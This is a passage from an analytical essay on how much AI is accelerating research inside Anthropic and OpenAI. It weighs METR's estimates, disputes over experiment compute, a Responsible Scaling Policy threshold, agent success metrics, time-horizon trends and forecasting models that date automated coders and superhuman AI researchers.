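Cotra had already accepted something close to this implication when she wrote that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people. So the 98% does not contradict her argument, but it shows how strong a claim one has to accept. The table suggests that even Kwa's modest 2.5 has consequences that many managers would reject. People's intuitions about such trades may be poor, because nobody has had to make one.

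Expectations were also much lower earlier in the year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### The dispute over experiment compute

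Tadepalli's strongest objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Cotra's second step requires experiment compute to have stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute was running at twice that trend, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

He also gives a reason to expect such growth. When researchers can try more ideas, each additional chip for experiments is worth more to the company. It would be strange if Anthropic's researchers became far more productive and the company didn't give them more computing power. The remark about trying far more ideas fits this, since testing those ideas takes computing power.

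Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, turns the argument into a division of credit. In Greenblatt's model,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company raises experiment compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Labour's part of METR's 80% is then 44% of the whole acceleration (55% of 80%), so AI's share is less than half.

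Cotra's estimate changes even more. If compute grows in step with labour, tripling the rate of software progress takes an uplift of 3 instead of 9. The required range falls from 4–9 to 2–3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and the new range includes Kwa's estimate from the code. Anthropic could then have doubled its pace without the enormous uplift that Tadepalli finds implausible.

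It is less clear whether Anthropic could add that much compute. Extra chips for experiments must be bought or taken from training runs or paying customers, and each one may cost the company more than the last. The faster that cost rises, the less compute Anthropic should add and the more credit goes to AI. In this model, though, AI gets 80% of the joint credit only if the cost of an additional chip more than doubles each time experiment compute doubles.

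Anthropic has far more compute than it used to. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers, and spending that quadruples every year is growing at a constant rate. The figures show that Anthropic could expand its experiments, but not that it expanded them faster than before.

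AI may also be indirectly responsible for the gain from the extra compute, if Anthropic bought that compute because AI had made its researchers faster. METR's 80% could be right if it includes this indirect effect, while Tadepalli's 44% is right about the direct effect. The direct effect matters for forecasts because a speedup that needs ever more chips will run into limits of money and supply sooner than one that comes from better models. It also matters for policy, and Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would be more effective than METR's account suggests.

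He also cites Google DeepMind, whose newest models are competitive again. If better internal AI decided progress, he argues, a company with weaker internal models should not have caught up. This is weaker evidence, because public releases reveal little about a company's internal models, and Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's may still be behind.

### What would settle it

It would be most useful to know Anthropic's experiment compute before and after October 2025. If it stayed on trend, the uplift was very likely close to Cotra's estimate, but if it doubled or tripled relative to trend, a much smaller uplift would be enough to explain the same progress.

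Anthropic may eventually publish something of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published, lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. During METR's visit, however, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. The split between experiments and training is a different measurement, but it would probably be at least as commercially sensitive.

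Anthropic could also ask its researchers how much staff or compute they would give up to keep their AI, a question that is harder to answer carelessly than an emoji poll. Kwa suggests measuring how researchers now divide their time between coding and other work. A randomised trial would provide better evidence than either, but developers have become so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run one. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence that persuaded METR.

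### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the company meets it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
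- The speedup is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's position shifted quickly during 2026. In April it said that AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

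METR read both versions. It calculated from figures in the private one that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in early November, in the filing for its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

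She is probably right about the second condition, which requires only that the link to AI be plausible. Tadepalli's argument weakens that link but doesn't refute it, because even he attributes a large part of the speedup to AI. The first condition is harder to judge. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included an unusually slow stretch. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and against a faster baseline, the same progress could be less than twice as fast. But the condition also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects and has not yet observed. Since Anthropic says it may reach one "imminently", it would struggle to argue that it is still below the threshold.

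## What do other measurements say about the automation of AI research?

METR's estimate covers one company and depends on evidence that few people have seen. OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside groups publish other measurements that are easier to inspect, but most of them track things like how long AI agents run or how much of the code they write, rather than the speed of progress.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

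The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that the company would have AI able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements and was making strong progress toward the second.

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled person a few days. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). That date presumably assumes no deliberate slowdown, since OpenAI also says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

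An agent can meet the intern definition even if a researcher has to correct it several times. In the six months before the post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Replacing a junior employee is a harder test for such a system. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a spring survey in which 18 Anthropic researchers were more cautious. One thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of getting there with three more months of work on the software around the model. Brown was talking about a newer model, and doing most tasks better than an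 intern is also easier than doing the whole job.

### How much OpenAI's agents do

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of agent running time each) for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

This figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. It therefore does not mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research. If three agents each spend a day on an idea that the researcher then throws away, they add three agent-workdays but no progress. But the figure can understate what agents contribute. When Claude took two hours to trace the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it used a quarter of an agent-workday and saved two or three human workdays.

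Spending has a similar weakness, because researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth rate. These sums do show that researchers find agents worth using.

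OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. That fraction probably understates planning's role because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small units of text that models produce. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines.

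Researchers' behaviour provides some evidence that does not depend on counting output. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests agents solve a common practical problem, though it does not show how much time they save.

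The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too, so some of the increase may have happened without better agents. Tadepalli raised the same problem about Anthropic.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI published more figures on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* post. Agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In March the figure was 23%. This measure counts only tasks that agents complete without human help, so it is a better indicator of automation than running time.

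Udinmwen reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. It will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate only those.

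OpenAI's classification of the tasks is also somewhat uncertain. For its September figures, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need, since nobody had done the same tasks by hand.

Agents can finish much longer tasks when a person corrects them than they can alone. This mostly explains the apparent inconsistency between OpenAI's September goal, an "intern" that can do tasks lasting several days, and its November figure, which shows the intern still failing at most tasks lasting a few hours. What agents can do with help may matter more for research speed, but full automation depends on what they can do alone.

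### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Their answers correspond to a labour uplift of about 1.3.

The total uplift is 1.3 times the speedup researchers already got from GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 made them twice as fast, which is the coding speedup Anthropic's staff reported in early 2026, the total is 2.6, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic. A total of 10 would mean GPT-5.2 had already made researchers almost eight times as fast, which hardly anyone believed at the time. Either OpenAI gets much less from its AI than Cotra thinks Anthropic does, or researchers are poor judges of such trades.

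The spring estimates were lower still. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true labour uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6, while staff estimates averaged 4. Todd calculated that an uplift of 1.6 would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power.

Estimates also differed on how much uplift would double the overall pace of progress. In April Anthropic estimated that it would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what the company was then seeing. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought about 5 would be enough and that the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8. By October METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, while even the company's own informal polls gave an uplift of only 12. Unless most of the speedup came from something other than AI, Anthropic's estimate of 40 was much too high.

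### Anthropic's shares of code and research

The best-known measure of automation at Anthropic is the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which passed 80% by May. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would get less than twice as much done at a 90% share, rather than the ten times as much one might infer, because AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little.

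One of Anthropic's examples shows why the gain is hard to value. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise. Although the fixes were useful, the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

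Several of Anthropic's other measures come closer to research itself:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speedup of a small training program | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 |
| Claude's next step beats the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI R&D work that Claude led | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

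The training-program test gives Claude a fixed goal and an exact measure of success. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so Claude is far better than people at this kind of work. In the safety project that Anthropic published in April, the agents also did much better than two human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In a week, the researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

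Choosing the next step is closer to research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea. The share of moments where the judge preferred Claude's idea rose from 51% to 64% across models. The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The rise is more informative, since every model faced the same moments.

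*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate in September. It is the broadest of these measures and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The effect on research speed is hard to infer from this share. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the real speedup could be much greater.

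Todd has extrapolated these shares, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic itself expects the numbers to change if companies agree to pace development.

### Google DeepMind's return to the front

Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recovery is evidence against a decisive role for internal AI, and the argument is somewhat persuasive. If Anthropic progressed at twice its old pace for a year, a rival that started level and kept the old pace would end the year twelve months behind. DeepMind must have found a way to speed up too, unless Anthropic's lead is mostly in models it has not released.

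More computing power could have helped, but it takes a lot of compute to replace help from AI. In Greenblatt's model, a company with no help from AI would need nearly five times the experiment compute to double its software progress. DeepMind's researchers more likely get much of the same help from somewhat weaker models. If so, its return to the front suggests that a company does not need the best AI to speed up its research. This is evidence against a runaway lead for one company, but not against a large speedup across the industry.

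### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely used public measure of how much work AI can do alone. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic says the length of these tasks has recently doubled every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

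METR can no longer measure the best models well. To estimate a 50% time horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at about half of them. Most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. A new version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer ones, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even that set as nearly saturated. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Todd thought other scores implied about 40 hours, but the longest task in the set was about 30 hours long.

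Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. METR has to pay a skilled person for a week just to time a 40-hour task once.

Time horizons can also overstate how well AI handles everyday research. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks at 50% success, but Todd puts its horizon at only one hour at 80% success, so researchers can't hand it a day's work and rely on the result. METR's tasks are also better defined than much of what researchers do. OpenAI's agents still fail at just over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers actually give them, months after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's tasks. The two results come from different models and different ways of estimating task length, but the gap is large enough to suggest that messy real work is much harder to automate.

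A November test by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up on four public measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This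 guards against choosing a curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training by trial and reward works best.

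AI progress can accelerate sharply without recursive self-improvement. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI became about 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in time horizons sped up in October 2024. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then, so a new way of training models explains these speedups much better than automated research does.

METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost entirely after the ECI began rising faster. The rise in Anthropic's version of the index since October 2025 is therefore in addition to that earlier acceleration. Epoch's April study is too old to confirm or refute this later rise.

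The price of computing power may provide a check that no AI company controls. Todd argues that if AI could replace expensive workers, the rent for chips should rise towards the value of the work the chips do. Rents usually fall by about 30% a year, but they rose by about 30% in the four months before Todd wrote in spring 2026. The rise could equally come from ordinary customers using coding agents, so it is weak evidence about research inside the companies.

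### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it compares the same kind of work with and without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools were so early, but the trial remains the best evidence that people can be badly wrong about their own speedup.

METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do make developers materially faster. METR could not measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Because those tasks were missing, the raw results probably understate the speedup.

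Many developers also now run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in parallel in three hours, timing each task separately gives three hours per task and misses most of the gain. METR is therefore looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents produce.

### Where the measures agree

The measures agree most clearly that automation is increasing. During 2026, agents took on much more of the work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their success rates rose on tasks they had mostly failed a few months earlier. The METR follow-up, which doesn't rely on either company's claims about itself, also found a speedup, whereas the 2025 trial had found a slowdown.

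They also agree that AI first takes over the work it does best, where someone has set the goal and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's agents still do very little high-level planning. Anthropic's test of next steps suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but people at both companies still set the research priorities.

The measurements agree much less on the size of the speedup. The OpenAI survey is more consistent with a labour uplift of 2x or 3x than 10x, while Anthropic's staff polls point to the higher figure. Most of the other measures can't be used to decide between these figures, because they count agents' work without showing how much sooner the next model arrives.

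## How do forecasters turn this evidence into a date?

To estimate a date, a forecaster needs a quantity measurable today, its growth rate, and the value it will have when the milestone arrives. This last value is usually the hardest to choose, because nobody has seen an AI that meets the milestone. All the dates below assume no deliberate slowdown.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Until mid-2026 the usual quantity was METR's time horizon. If it doubles at regular intervals, then

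arrival date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a time horizon of about one hour at 80% success. In April, the AI Futures Project reported Kokotajlo's guess that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 hours of work. Getting from one hour to 2,000 takes about 11 doublings. Kokotajlo thought the horizon was doubling every four months, so this would take about 44 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in late 2029.

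The same calculation with other values gives:

| Target horizon at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | Late 2029 | Early 2031 | Mid-2032 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2034 |

A target ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the fastest rate in the table and 23 months at the slowest. A change in the doubling time scales the whole interval, so it moves the date more when the target is far off.

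All three doubling times have some support. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, close to seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024, doubling every 7.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Epoch AI traced the recent speedup to the arrival of reasoning models, and a single trend line fitted across that change gives a rate that is wrong for both periods.

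The starting value is uncertain too. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success to be about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the fast rate. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March, she thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative.

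The forecast date also depends on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Using the easily checked tasks instead of METR's would move the date 17 months earlier, while using the internal tasks would move it four to six months later. The internal tasks are the better guide to when a company can automate its own research.

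These problems have worsened as models have improved. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### If each doubling is quicker than the last

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind AI 2027, started from the same formula. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7's 15-minute horizon at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a six-week horizon, while Lifland's central guess was a ten-year horizon, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

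Ten years is 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, Lifland's superhuman coder should have arrived in 2031, yet his median from this method was 2027. Part of the difference came from AI speeding up research along the way. Much of the rest came from the 45% chance he gave to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

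d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This never exceeds 10*d*, however large *n* becomes. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, by the end of 2028, so raising the target from ten years to a hundred hardly changes the date. In the Opus 4.6 example, the same assumption shortens the wait from 44 months to 27.

The argument for superexponential growth is that a person who can handle a one-month project can usually handle a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two seems a bigger step. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would also have no finite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point. But Lifland and Jurkovic noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, so the human pattern might not apply to AI. The available data cannot settle whether growth is superexponential, and the answer affects the date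 as much as anything METR measures.

A second method in the same forecast began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for everything the test leaves out, such as huge codebases and work without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates of the time needed to close seven of these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and FutureSearch's add up to about 75. That explains much of the difference between Lifland's date of 2028 and FutureSearch's date of 2032.

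The code for this method also had a bug. AI was supposed to multiply the speed of progress by 1.1 at the start, about 1.9 at the halfway point and 8.5 at the end, but the code used 3.1 at the halfway point. The extra early speedup made the median forecast about nine months earlier. The group disclosed the error in December 2025.

### The AI Futures Model

By then the group had built a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which puts the feedback from automation at the centre. Its inputs include projections of training compute, experiment compute and human staff, along with estimates of how quickly AI's skills improve and how quickly good ideas run out. The simulation then repeats a loop:

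1. The AI's current effective compute determines how much of the coding it can do and how good its research taste is.
2. Human and AI coders together carry out experiments, as far as experiment compute allows.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. What it learns improves the algorithms. Together with training compute, this sets the effective compute of the next AI.

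Until the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, coding is the main thing that changes. In the original version, the modellers extended the time-horizon trend to guess how much effective compute an AC needs, and the loop determined when a company would have that much. After the AC, further gains in coding help less and less because experiment compute is limited, so the time to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends mostly on research taste. That time is short if the AI's taste is already good when coding becomes fully automated and improves a lot for a given amount of progress.

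Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster therefore gives a range for every quantity. The program runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and the results form a distribution of dates.

The forecasters adjust that distribution by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that the AC could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

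### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 METR published an alternative by Thomas Kwa with eight. Its two main equations are

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

*S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *S′* is the rate at which it grows. *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ determine the returns to labour and compute, and β determines how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out.

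In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how quickly AI takes over more of the work as it becomes more capable.

A rough calculation comes close to the published result. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do 25–50% of the tasks, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year. With *v* in the middle of Kwa's range, this raises the log-odds of automation, ln(f ÷ (1 − f)), by about 0.9 a year. Going from 37.5%, the midpoint of the starting range, to 99% requires an increase of 5.1, which takes a little under six years and ends in late 2031. It takes three years at one end of Kwa's range for *v* and more than eight at the other.

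The simulations also account for automation speeding up research and for compute and staff growing more slowly after 2029. Their median date for 99% automation is around 2032.

Kwa made several cautious choices in his model. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model neither uses time horizons nor treats research taste as a separate skill. He still thought that any reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone slows it.

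His main criticism of the larger model concerns superexponential growth. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely, and recommended measuring more direct quantities, such as labour uplift. In August, the AI Futures Project similarly listed disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of its time-horizon method and gave more weight to uplift.

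Kwa's model can also use newer evidence, because it sets uplift equal to 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the fraction automated. His later uplift estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic corresponds to 60% automation in the second quarter of 2026. At the same rate of 0.9 a year, automation reaches 99% in early 2031. Cotra's uplift of 10 corresponds to 90% in October, which moves the date to mid-2029. But if automation rose from under half to 90% in nine months, it is moving about four times as fast as the model assumes, and 99% would arrive before mid-2029.

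### How the AI 2027 authors changed their minds

The group's published forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The dates are not strictly comparable because the milestone changed from a superhuman coder to the slightly less demanding AC, and then to the SAR.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: Lifland 2030, Jurkovic 2028 | |
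| May 2025 | Lifland's two models each move two years later, to 2029 and 2030 | Changes after outside feedback |
| December 2025 | AC: Lifland mid-2032, Kokotajlo late 2029 | A smaller speedup from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo mid-2028, with a similar shift for Lifland | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower target |
| August 2026 | AC: Lifland January 2030. SAR: Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | Uplift and revenue join time horizons as inputs |
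| November 2026 | SAR: probably during 2027, for all of them | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The change in December came more from rethinking the model than from new evidence. With median parameters, the old model gave a date of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The group had concluded that partly automated coding would speed up research much less than they once thought. METR's assessment later gave a high estimate of this same speedup.

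The April change had more to do with data. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, and new models followed it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the target horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the simple formula, the faster doubling brings the AC forward by about 19 months and the lower target by another six, but his actual median moved by about a year and a half.

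In August the group began to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, even after a correction for the unusually large jump with Mythos Preview, and that would bring the date forward to November 2027. Mowshowitz warns that a small change in the growth rate moves the date of an exponential forecast a long way.

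Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the AC from uplift, revenue and time horizons, even though he had chosen the parameters before working out the results. This agreement made him somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues moved their forecasts to much earlier dates.

### An acceleration of 1.7

The figure of 1.7 comes from METR's main estimate of 1.9, counting only the 80% of the increase credited to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Applying the 80% as an exponent instead gives a similar result, 1.9^0.8 = 1.67.

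The inputs matter more than the method of division. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3, which would make AI's contribution 1.2 or 2.6. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute deserves much of the credit, his 44% share for AI reduces 1.7 to about 1.4. He also calculates that an uplift like the one in OpenAI's survey would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12 (Tadepalli), though he expects the true figure to be higher.

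Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Forecasters should expect a few surprises of that size, but this one concerned the model's central quantity.

A value of 1.7 or more should reduce a forecaster's trust in the model as well as shorten the forecast. Suppose the forecaster was 90% sure that the model was sound, and the model gave such a value a 4% chance. The other 10% went to an alternative that gave it a 50% chance. After seeing such a value, the forecaster should put the alternative at about 58% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.036)). They should also doubt the measurement somewhat, because METR's range is wide. When a noisy estimate falls in a range the forecaster thought very unlikely, the true value is probably somewhat less extreme.

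Lifland and colleagues tested changes to the model's parameters and structure that might explain the error, but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes.

### The November dates

They used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
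| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

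The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and estimates when AI's taste will match that of the best human researcher. The later date allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The estimate depends heavily on how good AI's taste is now. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks whose answers someone can check.

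The data for labour uplift are Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. They reported an uplift of about 4 in March and 12 in October. The questions were different, but at face value the gain over having no AI (uplift minus 1) rose from 3 to 11 in seven months, doubling in a little under four months. Lifland and colleagues note that the staff may be too optimistic, while an exponential curve may be too cautious because it leaves out the extra speed that automation brings.

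Automation levels come from Anthropic's ratings of how much of each research task Claude does. A crude version of the method uses only the share of work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. An S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% reaches 99% in about June 2027. Lifland and colleagues used Anthropic's fuller breakdown and got a later date. Both curves are uncertain because the recent rise is steep and the last few per cent may be the hardest work to automate.

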